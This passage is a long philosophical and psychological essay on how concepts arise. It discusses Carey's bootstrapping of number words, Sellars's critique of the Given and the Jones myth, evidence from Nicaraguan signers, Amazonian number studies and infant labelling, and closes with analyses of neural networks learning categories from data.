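Georges Rey, another philosopher, raised the circularity objection in *Innate and Learned* (2014). He argued that a learner has to understand an analogy to use it. To match the words to the groups, a child must grasp that three differs from two as two differs from one. According to Carey, Rey thinks the child needs an idea of the successor relation to notice this, meaning the relation that leads from each number to the next. Rey also argued that evidence about when children start to use a concept does not show what their minds could express all along.

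Carey considers Rey's notion of what a mind could express empty. If people possess every concept they could eventually use, then newborns possess *democracy* in a sense nobody would deny. Baldwin had made much the same complaint about theorists who found "potential" judgements in a baby. Carey says only the concepts a child can use now are available for learning.

Carey also denies that a child needs the successor relation to notice the pattern. The child only needs to find that taking two things from three leaves one, and that taking one from two leaves one. Infants' ways of representing quantity already allow this, and it is much less than a rule for every number. She agrees that no one can line up two orders without having both, but says the child has spent more than a year building them. Beck defends her by arguing that constraints on how a mind works can guide learning even if the learner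 has no concept of them. For example, the tracking system adds a symbol for each new thing, so it follows a rule about one more without containing a statement of that rule.

We can test this by taking the concept out of the description. Instead of saying that the child "notices that three is one more than two", we can say that the child "pairs off the two groups and has one thing left over", which an infant can do. But the child must then respond to the leftover thing in the same way for groups of one and two as for groups of two and three, and connect both cases with a move along the list. Carey says the child does this by analogy. She has not shown in detail how, but she cites two animal studies as evidence that it doesn't require an advanced concept of number.

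In 2009 Margaret Livingstone and colleagues trained four young rhesus macaques to choose the larger of two groups of up to 21 dots. On alternate days the monkeys learned to choose the later of two symbols from an arbitrary list of 21. They were rewarded with one pulse of juice or water for each dot in the group they chose, or with as many pulses as the chosen symbol's position in the list. When they first had to choose between dots and a symbol, such as four dots and a 7, they chose the one that earned more drink. They had matched the two orders without further training, though the drinks had given them a common measure.

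The other study tested Alex, an African grey parrot whom Irene Pepperberg had trained for over thirty years. Alex could say how many things were in groups of up to six and could name the written numerals 1 to 6. Pepperberg taught him to name the numerals 7 and 8, and then that 7 is bigger than 6 and 8 is bigger than 7. Nobody had used these words to him for groups of seven or eight, yet he said "seven" the first time someone asked how many treats were in a group of seven. For eight treats he said "seven" and at once corrected himself. When experimenters showed him three groups of coloured blocks and asked which colour had seven or eight, he was right 11 times out of 12.

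As Carey points out, Alex had jumped to a conclusion, since 7 might have meant any number above six. He also could not count or recite the words in order, so he did not do exactly what she thinks children do. Nobody knows how he judged the size of the groups. But he worked out what a new word meant from its place in an order, without anyone telling him whether he was right. This makes Carey's account more plausible, though one highly trained parrot is weak evidence about how toddlers learn.

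### A program that learns to count

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, responded to complaints that bootstrapping is vague or circular by building a computer model of it. The model's hypotheses are short programs that take a group of things and return a number word. It assembles them from fifteen basic operations:

- Three test whether a group has exactly one, two or three members.
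- Four work on groups, by selecting a member, removing members, joining two groups or finding what they share.
- Four are logical: *and*, *or*, *not* and *if*.
- Three work on the memorised list, by moving to the next word, moving to the previous word or checking whether two words are the same.
- One is recursion, which lets a program use itself as a step.

A one-knower's program returns "one" if the group has one member and otherwise gives no answer. A cardinal-principle knower's program also returns "one" for a single thing, but for any larger group it removes a member, finds the word for what is left, and moves to the next number word. Given three cats, it removes one cat and then another, assigns "one" to the last cat, and moves forward twice to reach "three".

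The model chooses between programs by Bayes' rule:

*P*(program | data) ∝ *P*(data | program) × *P*(program)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of a program after the learner has heard some number words. It is proportional to the likelihood (the probability of those words if the program were correct) times the prior (the probability of the program before the learner heard them). Short programs that reuse their parts have a higher prior, and programs with recursion get an extra penalty.

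In the main simulation, a program that returns the word the learner hears gets a likelihood of 0.775 for that example. A program that returns a wrong word gets 0.025, and one that gives no answer gets 0.1, because the model then picks one of ten words at random. Suppose, with an invented prior, that the two-knower's program starts out a thousand times less probable than the one-knower's. When the learner hears "two" about two things, the two-knower's program returns that word and the one-knower's gives no answer, so each such example multiplies the relative probability of the two-knower's program by 7.75. After four examples it has risen by a factor of about 3,600, which makes the two-knower's program more probable.

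The penalty on recursion was much larger and made recursive programs about 72 billion times less probable. Thirteen correct uses of words above "three" would still be enough to outweigh it in a comparison with the three-knower's program, ignoring any difference in length. The researchers took word frequencies from transcripts of speech to young children, where these words are rarer than "one" and "two". So the model learned "one", then "two", then "three", and then switched to a program that gave the right word for every group. After 200 examples, the simplest counting program had a posterior probability of about 39%, while a program that covered only the first three words had less than 0.001%.

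The model could also learn a system like Jan's. When the researchers gave it examples in which six things were "one" and seven were "two", it learned to start again after "five", though they had to steer its search towards some recursive programs. With ordinary examples, the model did not choose such a program, because it was longer and gave the wrong words for larger groups. This answers the objection that the learner must rule out circular number systems in advance. But if the list of words itself went back to "one" after "fifty", the model would do the same. Piantadosi and colleagues only suggest that similar reasoning could teach a child that the next word is always new.

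The fifteen operations don't include a successor rule, so the model isn't circular. But the researchers built in exact tests for one, two and three, the ability to remove a single thing, an ordered list, logic and recursion. Every hypothesis also relates groups to words on the list, so the learner never considers whether "five" might name a colour. When the model begins to count depends on the penalty they chose. With no extra penalty, it begins soon after learning "one", and with a very heavy penalty it stays at "four" for a long time. The counting program uses *if* but not *or*, so it matters less that children may not have the concept *or* at this age.

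Piantadosi and colleagues argue that new concepts come from combining old operations in a new way. Carey objects that this leaves no new primitive to explain, because the operations can already express what the words will mean. She doubts that children start with a concept *two* that only needs a name. In her account, learning "one", "two" and "three" helps the child learn how the rest of the list works, whereas Piantadosi's model could in principle find the counting program without learning them first. She also wants an explanation of why a child would consider just these operations. Piantadosi and colleagues kept about 11,000 hypotheses to compute their results, and each further operation would add many more.

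The two accounts also make different predictions. In the model, a child who heard only "one," "two" and "three" used for groups would never go further, since a simpler program would explain everything she heard. If analogy drives the change, those three words might be enough. Researchers couldn't ethically keep larger numbers from a child, but they could give some three-knowers extra examples of larger numbers and see whether that helps. Piantadosi and colleagues cite a study by Susan Levine and colleagues in which children who heard more about numbers knew more number-word meanings, even after allowing for family background. That fits the model and counts against the idea that the ability simply matures, but it doesn't show which words helped.

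### What children who count correctly still do not know

Carey holds that cardinal-principle knowers differ from subset-knowers because they have learned the pattern. If so, a child who can hand over five toys should know that when one thing is added to a group, the next number word applies. In 2012 Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner tested 84 cardinal-principle knowers and found that many did not know this for all the words in their counting list, or could not say which of two words meant more. The children did best with very small numbers such as five and worse with numbers such as twenty-five, even if they could count past thirty.

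Pierina Cheung, Miriam Rubenson and Barner followed this up in 2017 with 100 children aged four to seven. Children were about five and a half or six before they could apply the rule to all the numbers they could count, or knew that every number has a successor. That was roughly two years after they learned to count out a group correctly.

A child may also know which word follows "fifty-two" only because she has memorised it. *Everything is Infinite* describes a test to distinguish memory from knowledge of a rule. Children say which number comes after familiar ones, up to 271, and then do the same in an invented language. A child can't have memorised what follows "Mobi-five", but she can work it out if she knows how number words combine.

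These findings suggest that children can pass Give-N without having made Carey's induction. A child may only have learned to recite the words as she hands over toys, and to stop at the word the experimenter used. This routine works for every number she can recite, which would explain why she suddenly succeeds with all of them. It also doesn't require the analogy Rey criticised. But a child who can produce seven toys but doesn't know that adding one makes eight still lacks an inference that belongs to the concept *seven*.

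Carey can reply that the counting routine follows the successor rule before the child understands it, and she describes much of the child's early knowledge as implicit. But then she can no longer claim that the child succeeds at three and a half because of an induction about all the number words in her list. Bootstrapping might still explain what happens at five or six, when the child has a longer list with a repeating pattern to learn from. The Piantadosi model has a similar difficulty, because its counting program treats all the number words alike and children don't. Piantadosi and his colleagues suggest that a child might use such a program before she can reason about how it works.

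A child who has heard that numbers never end may misunderstand what this means. Piantadosi and colleagues quote an interview in which a child said that numbers go up to "million and ninety-nine" and then back to zero. The child had heard people say that numbers "go on and on", and thought this meant that you start over.

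## Acquiring concepts by learning a language

In Carey's account, children recite number words for months before the words stand for numbers. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars thought that even the concept of red begins in much the same way. A child learns to say "red" at the right moments and only later understands what she is saying. Until then, in his view, she has sensations of red but is not aware of anything as red.

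### What Locke, Berkeley and Hume took for granted

Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), criticised philosophers who thought that all knowledge of the world rests on sensations. In section 6 he attributed to them three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Anyone who has a sensation of red knows, without inferring it, that what she senses is red.
2. Nobody has to learn to have sensations.
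3. People have to learn to know that something is of a certain kind.

Sellars rejected the first. In section 7 he pointed out that a baby could have a sensation of a red triangle without seeing, or even seeming to see, that anything in front of her was red and triangular.

Sellars then turned to the old dispute about abstraction, in which Locke, Berkeley and Hume disagreed about how anyone can think of colour or triangles in general. He found that Locke (section 26), Berkeley (section 27) and Hume (section 28) never asked how people become aware of a specific kind, such as one shade of crimson that can appear in many places. He concluded that all three thought people are aware of such kinds "simply by virtue of having sensations and images", an assumption he called a form of the "Myth of the Given".

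Sellars replies in section 45 that someone who can notice a kind of thing already has the concept of it, so noticing can't explain how she got the concept. Cassirer had raised a similar objection to explaining concepts by comparing several things, but Sellars applied it to the awareness of a single thing as red.

Vinci (2017), in *The Missing Argument in Sellars's Case against Classical Sense Datum Theory*, objects that Sellars never argued against an obvious reply, which is to give up the third claim and say that people are born able to recognise specific shades. Sellars remarked only that this would go against the empiricist tradition. Vinci reconstructs the missing argument from Sellars's other papers. According to this argument, a person who sees the whiteness of the snow really sees *that the snow is white*, and Sellars took this kind of awareness to consist in abilities to use language.

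The first step of this argument is plausible, but the second is the point in dispute. Sellars introduced it with the words "Let us assume" in the passage Vinci quotes. A child who can't talk might still see that snow is white. So Sellars gave good reasons to distinguish having a sensation from being aware of a kind, but he did not prove that such awareness requires language.

### From trained responses to a practice

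In section 29 Sellars began his own account with a simple link between the word "red" and red things. If a child has to notice that red things are alike before she can form the link, the explanation is circular again. So the link has to form without her noticing this, as a pigeon's habit of pecking at red lights does. Her sensations help to cause the response, but she learns to respond to objects such as tomatoes and postboxes, not to the sensations themselves.

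Adults find it hard to imagine a learner who has no concepts yet. Sellars warned in section 30 against picturing the learner as someone "in a strange forest on a dark night", who knows that there are trees and paths around her and only has to find out where they are. A theorist who pictures her this way commits the psychologist's fallacy, because he attributes to her his own knowledge that the world contains things, kinds and facts.

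Suppose, then, that her parents smile when she says "red" at a tomato and correct her when she says it at a lime. After enough training she gets it right, but a parrot might too. The philosopher H. H. Price, mentioned in Section 31, mocked the idea that responding reliably could be enough for meaning as the "thermometer view", since a thermometer also responds reliably to its surroundings.

The child's parents therefore have to train her to move between sentences as well. She learns to follow "This is red" with "This is coloured" and not with "This is green". She also learns to connect words with actions, for example by handing over the red cup after saying that she will. Sellars argued in section 31 that "red" would not describe anything without such connections. The word "and" depends on them too, since nobody can learn it by responding to a thing called *and*.

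At the third stage she masters the practice as a whole. Sellars describes in section 14 a young man in a tie shop who has always seen colours in daylight. When the shop installs electric light, he calls a blue tie green, and he has to learn that ties can look green without being green. For this he needs to know something about lighting and which conditions are good for judging colours. Sellars concludes in section 19 that someone can have the concept *green* only as one of a whole set of concepts, so although she may learn the habits one at a time, none of them is the concept by itself.

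This training might still seem circular. If the child follows the rule "Say 'red' when you see something red", she has to recognise red things before she can obey it. Sellars raised this difficulty in sections 33 and 34, and in later work he answered it by separating rules that tell someone what to do from rules about how things ought to be. A clock ought to strike twelve at noon, but only the clockmaker has to know this and make it happen. Similarly, it ought to be the case that children say "red" when someone shows them a tomato and asks its colour. Parents who understand this rule make the child's behaviour fit it.

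A second threat of circularity concerns knowledge. According to section 35, someone who says "This is green" expresses knowledge only if she also knows that she is a reliable judge of green things. It seems she could learn this only from earlier observations, which would have required still earlier ones. Sellars replied in section 37 that she must now remember that certain things were green and that she called them green, but she need not have known this at the time. The man at the station likewise felt irritated first and only afterwards classed the feeling as anger.

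The demand in section 35 is probably too strong for a theory of how concepts arise. It concerns what entitles someone to claim knowledge, which Kant called the question of right. A four-year-old who has never wondered whether she is reliable can still think that a frog is green, and can be mistaken about it.

### Jones and the concept of a thought

Parents can teach a child the word "cow" by pointing to cows, but they can't point to a thought. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* explains that this was a serious problem for Sellars because he thought the child couldn't get the concept of a thought by noticing her own thoughts. She would already need the concept to notice them.

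Sellars answered with a story about prehistoric people whose language describes only public things, such as stones, weather and behaviour (section 48). They can say "not", "or" and "all", and can discuss what would happen if it rained. In section 49 he lets them say what someone's words mean and whether they are true, and in section 52 he lets them invent theories about things nobody can observe. They still have no words for thoughts or sensations.

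One of them, Jones, wonders why people act intelligently even when they are silent. For example, a fisherman says "This knot is loose" and tightens it. The next day he tightens another loose knot without a word. In section 56, Jones proposes that something like speech occurred inside the man on both days and was the real cause of what he did. These inner episodes mean what the spoken words would have meant. But section 57 limits the comparison, since they involve no hidden moving tongue and no sound.

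At first Jones and his neighbours apply this theory only on the evidence of behaviour. Then, in section 59, Jones trains them to apply it to themselves. When Dick behaves like someone who thinks it will rain and says "I am thinking that it will rain", Jones applauds. When the words don't fit Dick's behaviour, Jones frowns. Eventually Dick can report his thoughts fairly reliably without first observing what he does. He now has a way of knowing his thoughts that nobody else has, but it relies on a concept he learned in public.

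Jones's second theory, in section 60, is about sensations. People sometimes seem to see a red triangle when there isn't one. Jones suggests that they are in an inner state that red triangles usually cause, and he models this state on a small red triangular wafer. According to section 61, the state itself is neither red nor triangular. Such states resemble and differ from one another much as the colours and shapes of things do, so a sensation of red is more like one of orange than one of green. In section 62, Jones's neighbours learn to report these states too.

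Jones can think before anyone has the concept of a thought, just as people digested food before anyone had the concept of digestion, so the story isn't circular on that account. A better objection is that his neighbours can already talk about meaning. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1957 that to mean something by a remark is, roughly, to intend it to affect a hearer who recognises that intention. If he is right, anyone who fully understands talk of meaning already has the concept of an intention, so Jones can't be the first to introduce concepts of the mind.

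Sellars believed instead that people first say what words mean and then extend this way of talking to thoughts. In his view, to say that the German word "rot" means *red* is to say that it plays the part in German that "red" plays in English, and this doesn't mention anybody's intentions. Given this account of meaning, the story shows how people could acquire the concept of a thought without getting it from introspection, though it isn't evidence that they did.

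### Awareness without words

Infants and animals also seem to classify things. Three-month-olds treat new cats like the cats they have seen, and ten-month-olds can tell a duck from a shoe. In 1956 Sellars could have answered that the infants respond to cats and ducks without being aware of them as anything, but he later gave up this position.

O'Shea (2017), in *'Psychological Nominalism' and the Given, from Abstract Entities to Animal Minds*, distinguishes two quite different claims in what Sellars called "psychological nominalism". One is the famous statement in section 29 that all awareness of kinds "is a linguistic affair". The other is that a psychologist could in principle give an entirely causal explanation of how people think and talk. The psychologist would not have to claim that minds grasp abstract things such as redness, and would not use words such as "means" or "ought".

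Sellars later qualified the first claim. O'Shea reports that by 1981 Sellars thought natural selection could give animals systems that map their surroundings, as it has given bees, and that humans undoubtedly have a primitive system of this kind too. He now found the idea of innate, prelinguistic awareness of something *as* something "perfectly intelligible".

This concession greatly weakens section 45. If a baby can be aware of something as food before she talks, perhaps she can notice a kind of thing without learning a word for it, though Sellars could still say that her awareness falls short of a concept. The second claim still stands, and it is more useful here because it requires an account of learning in which the learner never relies on a meaning she hasn't yet acquired. But O'Shea doubts that Sellars ever worked out clearly enough how such an account would fit with his view that meaning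 depends on rules.

It is also hard to say what a baby without concepts is aware of. Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, argued in "The Emergence of Thought" (1999) that we lack the vocabulary for it. We can describe nature as mindless, using causes and movements, and we can describe people using beliefs and intentions, but we have no way of describing what comes in between. Davidson thought this problem might have no solution.

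Davidson held that nobody can believe something without understanding that it might be false, and that creatures acquire this understanding only by communicating with one another about things they both respond to. He also thought that someone who believes that a cat went up a tree must have many other beliefs about cats and trees. On this view, a theorist who attributes that belief to an infant must also attribute many others.

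But a state can exist before anyone has the vocabulary to describe it, as the stages of a developing heart did before anatomists named them. Psychologists also have some of the words they need already. When a box is hidden from an infant, they can describe her resulting state by its cause, the information it carries and its effects on what she does. This description treats her as neither a mindless object nor a small adult. Davidson's point does hold for the exact content of her state. "She thinks that the box is behind the screen" describes that content with an adult's concepts, and there may be no English sentence that captures it exactly.

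The same applies to a child halfway through Sellars's training. Suppose she calls the right things red and knows that red things aren't green, but has no idea what a red lamp does to a white wall. By the strict standard of section 19, she has no colour concepts. Yet she can do much more than a trained pigeon. She can gradually learn to use a word in new combinations, draw conclusions from it and correct mistakes, so it makes more sense to say that she has part of what makes up the concept. On this view, her first trained response is a beginning of the concept, though not a small copy of the finished one.

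### Speakers who had no teachers

Sellars's child learns from people who already speak. Sellars did not explain how the first speakers learned to speak without such teachers. In section 48 he admitted that he was starting the Jones story in the middle, with people who had mastered a language.

Gauker (2025), in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, complains that neither Sellars nor Davidson explained how people use language to cooperate in the first place. He thinks that basic communication can rest on thinking in images, and that people then developed talk of meaning to correct and improve one another's speech. The first speakers surely needed some mental resources, but this proposal assumes that they could already think in images.

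Deaf children in Nicaragua developed a new language without teachers who knew it. Before the late 1970s, most deaf people there had little contact with one another. Many communicated by homesign, a set of gestures that a deaf person develops at home with hearing relatives. When new schools in Managua brought deaf children together, the teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish, but the children began to sign to one another. Younger children learned these signs and changed them, and the result was Nicaraguan Sign Language.

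Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Asli Özyürek described one such change in 2004. Nicaraguans who can hear usually show the rolling and the descent in a single movement when they gesture about something rolling downhill. Younger signers more often made one sign for rolling and another for going down. They could then use each sign separately, although the older children had given them few examples of this.

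These children had hearing families and lived in a society full of language, so their situation differed from that of the first human speakers. But their case shows that learners can end up with a richer language than the one they received.

### Number without number words

If language supplies some concepts, people without the relevant words should lack certain abilities. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen, Marie Coppola and colleagues reported on four deaf Nicaraguan adults who had grown up with homesign and never learned a conventional language. They had jobs, used money and lived among people who count.

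The homesigners retold short stories in which the number of things mattered. They held up fingers to show how many, but above three the number was often wrong, though usually close. They also made mistakes when they only had to make a group the same size as another group of more than three things, so their difficulty went beyond communication. Unschooled hearing Nicaraguans and deaf users of American Sign Language did much better.

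People in some Amazonian societies have similar difficulties. In 2004 Pierre Pica and colleagues tested 55 speakers of Mundurukú, which has number words only up to about five, and compared them with ten French speakers. The Mundurukú speakers were about as good as the French speakers at judging which of two large groups of dots was larger, but they made many more mistakes in exact subtraction when the first number was greater than four or five.

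The Pirahã of Brazil have no words for exact numbers. Peter Gordon reported in 2004 that they had trouble matching groups of more than two or three things. But when Michael Frank and colleagues tested 14 Pirahã adults in 2008, the adults were almost always right if they could set out their objects alongside the originals. They made more mistakes when the experimenter hid the original objects or laid them out in a different direction. Frank and colleagues concluded that number words help people remember and compare exact quantities, but that people don't need them to recognise that two groups match exactly.

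That conclusion is disputed. In 2012 Caleb Everett and Keren Madora found that people in another Pirahã village made errors on even the simplest matching task. They suggested that the people Frank tested may have done better because Madora had earlier taught number words in their village.

The homesigners are the stronger evidence for the effect of language, because they lived in a culture that counts and had everyday reasons to keep track of exact numbers. But there were only four of them, and they had missed a whole language, not just its number words. The results fit Carey's view that the two innate ways of representing quantity do not supply exact large numbers by themselves, but they don't show whether people also need the memorised list, the practice of counting or something else that comes with language.

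### Signs for thinking and knowing

Nicaraguan signers are also the nearest real counterpart to Jones's neighbours. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) compared eight adults who had been among the first children to attend the schools with ten younger signers who had arrived later and learned a more developed language. They recorded how often each person used signs for mental states, such as thinking and knowing, and tested whether each person understood that someone can have a false belief.

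In a typical story for such a test, a boy puts a toy away and doesn't see his sister move it. Someone who understands his false belief will expect him to look where he left it. Pyers and Senghas told their stories in pictures to keep the need for language low, and the signers chose the picture that completed each story.

The older signers used few signs for mental states and did poorly on the test, despite decades of experience with other people. The younger signers used more of these signs and scored higher. When Pyers and Senghas tested the older group again about two years later, those who had learned more signs for mental states had also improved at understanding false beliefs.

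The second round matters most because it followed the same people. It suggests that social experience alone was not enough and that learning to talk about beliefs helped. But the sample was small, and the signers were not randomly assigned to learn the signs. Spending more time with younger signers may have improved both their vocabulary and their understanding, without one causing the other. The signers who improved also learned from other people's talk, whereas Jones had to invent a theory.

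In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when an actor searched for a toy in its real place, which she had no way of knowing, than when she searched where she had last seen it. Later attempts to replicate such results have had mixed success. If the finding holds, infants keep track of what others have seen before they can talk about it, and language may help them use this information to make deliberate choices. This would be an example of the middle ground that Davidson found hard to describe.

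### What labels do for infants

Words can affect how infants group things before the infants can talk. In 2008 Kim Plunkett, Jon-Fan Hu and Leslie Cohen showed ten-month-olds drawings of invented animals that could be sorted into two sets by appearance. The infants saw the animals under four conditions. The researchers then tested, in silence, which new drawings the infants preferred to look at.

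| What infants heard with the drawings | How they grouped the animals |
|---|---|
| No names | Two categories |
| A different name for each set | Two categories |
| Two names assigned at random | No categories |
| One name for all the animals | One broad category |

The drawings were the same throughout, so the names made the difference. Names could lead the infants to merge two groups they would otherwise have formed, or prevent them from forming any groups. But the first row counts against a strong reading of Sellars, because the infants grouped the animals quite well without names.

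Naming can also help infants work out how many objects there are. In 2002 Fei Xu adapted the experiment in which infants had not expected to find both a duck and a shoe, and showed nine-month-olds a duck and a ball. When the experimenter used a different word for each, the infants looked longer if the screen then dropped to reveal only one object. They did not look longer when she called both "a toy", or when two different tones replaced the words. This suggests that infants take different names as a sign of different kinds of thing before they know what most words mean.

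At three and four months the effect may have little to do with names. Alissa Ferry, Susan Hespos and Sandra Waxman found in 2010 that infants of this age formed a category of dinosaurs or fish when each picture came with a spoken phrase, but not when it came with tones. In 2013 they reported that recordings of lemur calls worked as well as speech at that age, though no longer at six months. Three-month-olds can't have understood the calls as names, so perhaps such sounds just make them more attentive.

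Names therefore change which groups infants form, much as the father's word "red" grouped the postbox with the tomato. But infants can also form groups without names.

### Whether the concept belongs to the community

In Sellars's account, adults already have a practice of using "red" before the child takes part in it. Richard Rorty, whose reading of Sellars O'Shea quotes at length, went further. He compared acquiring concepts to turning eighteen, when a young person suddenly gains new rights and responsibilities. For Rorty, acquiring concepts changes the child's relation to other people and need not change anything inside her.

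This comparison leaves out learning. A person can be given the vote without learning anything, but nobody could give the homesigners the concept *seven* just by agreeing to treat them as having it. They would also have to become able to tell seven things from eight. O'Shea points out that Sellars, unlike Rorty, wanted a theory of how the mind works. Sellars's account needs one to explain why a child and a kitten can hear the same talk and only the child learns to join in.

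Other people help determine which concept a child acquires. Gauker's example is the German word "Gewohnheit", which English speakers translate sometimes as "habit" and sometimes as "custom". A child in Berlin learns to group cases that a child in London learns to separate, even though the two may have had much the same sensations and begun with the same innate sense of similarity.

This moves part of the explanation from the learner to the community. As with the father who taught "red", that is a defect only if the theorist claims to have explained how concepts first arose.

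The Nicaraguan case suggests how a community might build up a practice that none of its first members had. Each group of children could start from what the last one did, add a little and pass it on. But if someone had to have the concept of a belief before she could make up a sign for it, the sign only spread a concept that had arisen in some other way. The studies of adult signers began too late to show whether the children who added new signs already had the concepts.

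A community can also be wrong. For centuries most Europeans called whales fish, and a child who learned the word from them learned their mistake. If the concept were only the way those people talked, they could not have been mistaken. Sellars's answer, in section 38, was that empirical knowledge is "a self-correcting enterprise" that can question any claim, "though not all at once". Speakers respond to whales as well as to one another, and someone who finds that whales breathe air and suckle their young can use the community's other concepts to correct this one.

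## What is built into a network that learns concepts from data

People can list everything an artificial neural network starts with, because they chose or recorded it. They can also change one item on the list and train the network again. Neither is possible with a child who is about to learn the word "red". Networks are therefore a good place to test whether concepts can arise from a process that doesn't assume them, provided that the list is complete.

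### Training and what people settle beforehand

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. If the first list gives the colour of each point in a photograph, the second might give a score for each of a thousand words. The network gets from one to the other by multiplying and adding, using adjustable numbers called weights. The device that learned to sort miv cards had two weights, while a network that works on photographs usually has millions.

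The weights normally begin as random numbers, so the first scores are useless. Training repeatedly compares the output with a target and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In a network with a single weight *w*, an input of 1 and a target of 1, the output is 0.8 too low when *w* is 0.2. Adding a tenth of the error raises *w* to 0.28, and the next step raises it to 0.352. The principle is the same with millions of weights, but the training program has to calculate how much each one contributed to the error.

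Nothing in this procedure uses the concept that the network is supposed to acquire. A critic who suspects circularity has to look instead at what people settle before training begins:

- **Architecture** is the arrangement of the calculation. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filters at every place in an image, so it can detect in one corner a pattern that it learned in another.
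- **The objective** defines what counts as an error. One network may have to name photographs, and another to match them with sentences.
- **Data selection** determines which examples the network receives and how often.
- **Labels** are classifications that people attach to the examples, such as the word "dog" beside a photograph of a dog.

The network starts with an architecture and an objective. It receives the examples and labels as input, and a label plays the same role as the father saying "red" at the tomato.

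### Why a simple network learns broad distinctions first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyzes a network simple enough to solve exactly. Earlier simulations had trained more complicated networks on facts about living things. The networks' internal activity separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual species. Some psychologists think children's concepts develop in the same order.

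In the simple network, the input identifies an item and the output predicts its properties. A small example, adapted from one by Saxe and colleagues, has a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow. The canary and the salmon move, the oak and the rose have roots, and each of the four has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). Nobody tells the network that the canary and the salmon are both animals, but a single distinction between those two and the oak and rose accounts for several facts at once. Saxe and colleagues give each distinction a strength *s*, which measures how much of the data it accounts for. In this example, the distinction between animals and plants has a relative strength of about 1.7, compared with 1 for the distinction between canary and salmon.

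The network has two layers of weights, one after the other, so the amount *a* that it has learned of a distinction is the product of two weights. The correction to each weight also depends on the size of the other. Learning is therefore slow while both are small, and it speeds up as they grow. If the two start out equal, *a* changes at the rate

d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*) / *T*

where *T* sets the time scale. The solution is

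*a*(*t*) = *s* e^(2*st*/*T*) / (e^(2*st*/*T*) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀)

where *a*₀ is the value of *a* at the start. With *a*₀ = 0.01, a strong distinction and a weak one develop like this:

| Time | Share learned when *s* = 4 | Share learned when *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5*T* | 12% | 3% |
| 1*T* | 88% | 7% |
| 1.5*T* | over 99% | 17% |
| 2*T* | over 99% | 36% |
| 3*T* | over 99% | 80% |

The strong distinction reaches half its strength at about 0.75*T* and the weak one at about 2.3*T*. Broad distinctions tend to be strong because they account for more facts, so the network learns them first.

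This order depends on the architecture. With only one layer of weights, every distinction, strong or weak, reaches half its strength at about 0.7*T*. Even with the same data and objective, the network won't go through an early stage in which it separates animals from plants but not canaries from salmon.

During that stage, the two-layer network has learned how animals differ from plants but does not yet distinguish the salmon from the canary, so it predicts the average of the two. Its prediction that a salmon can fly rises to about 0.5, although nothing in the data supports this, and then falls to 0 as it learns to tell the two animals apart. Saxe and colleagues compare this mistake to children saying that worms have bones, which nobody taught them.

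Saxe and colleagues describe the small random weights as a blank slate. The weights can't be quite blank, because if *a*₀ were 0, *a* would never change. But random weights contain a trace of every possible distinction, including useless ones, such as one that groups canaries with oaks and salmon with roses. So the trace of the animal–plant distinction isn't a hidden concept of an animal, and the data determine which traces grow.

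### Properties that people have already named

The training data already depend on concepts. Someone who writes "moves" beside both the canary and the salmon has already treated flapping and swimming as the same kind of thing. The input also identifies each item, which presupposes that the learner can recognise a canary. Saxe and colleagues attribute that recognition to perception.

A different list of properties would produce different categories. Suppose that someone adds four true properties to the list. The canary and the rose are smaller than a shoebox and found in people's homes, while the salmon and the oak are larger than a shoebox and live in the wild. The distinction between small household things and large wild ones would then be stronger than the one between animals and plants (about 2.2 compared with 1.7), so the network would learn it first. This is Cassirer's objection again,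 and the equations don't resolve it, because they apply equally well to either list.

They do answer a narrower charge of circularity. Psychologists had suggested that we easily learn categories whose members share many features. Critics replied that we must know which features matter in order to find the members, and must know the members in order to find out which features matter. The network learns both together. Saxe and colleagues worked out when it can do so for a category of *K*ₒ objects that tend to share *K*ᶠ features, in a world of *N*ₒ objects and *N*ᶠ features. If each of those features occurs with probability *p* inside the category and *q* outside it, the category's coherence is

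*C* = [(*p* − *q*)² / *q*(1 − *q*)] × *K*ₒ*K*ᶠ / √(*N*ₒ*N*ᶠ)

The network learns the category only if its coherence, *C*, is above 1. Suppose each of the category's features belongs to every member and to half of all other objects, which makes the first part of the formula 1. Among 1,000 objects with 1,600 features, a category of 40 objects that share 40 features has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network can learn it. A category of 30 objects that share 30 features has a coherence of 0.71, so the network misses it. The network can learn which 40 features matter without being told in advance, but someone has to supply the full set of 1,600.

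Letting a learner add new features doesn't remove this requirement. *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (Amornbunchornvej, 2025) describes a learner that adds a dimension to its concepts when doing so explains enough of its past errors to be worth the extra complexity. But the dimension has to come from a larger space of possible experiences that the theorist specifies at the start.

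### One child's video and speech

Researchers can avoid named properties by starting with pictures. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used recordings from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They trained a network on 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of this video, about 1% of the child's waking life in those months.

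The network has one part for images and one for words, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists more similar when a frame and an utterance occurred together, and less similar when they didn't. If a parent often says "ball" when a ball is in view, the word's list should come to resemble the lists for pictures of balls. The training data doesn't specify which object the parent means, or that the parent means an object at all.

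To test the network, the researchers gave it a word and four images, and counted how often the image most similar to the word was the right one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. They tested 22 concepts with images from the child's own video and 64 with images of single objects on a white background.

| Network | Child's video, 22 concepts | New pictures, 64 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 61.6% | 34.7% |
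| Utterances paired with the wrong frames | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Image part left random | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web | 66.7% | 99.4% |

The second row shows that the network learned from words that came at the right moments. On the child's own video it came close to CLIP, which was trained on far more data. But it often failed with new pictures, scoring above 50% on only 16 of the 64 concepts.

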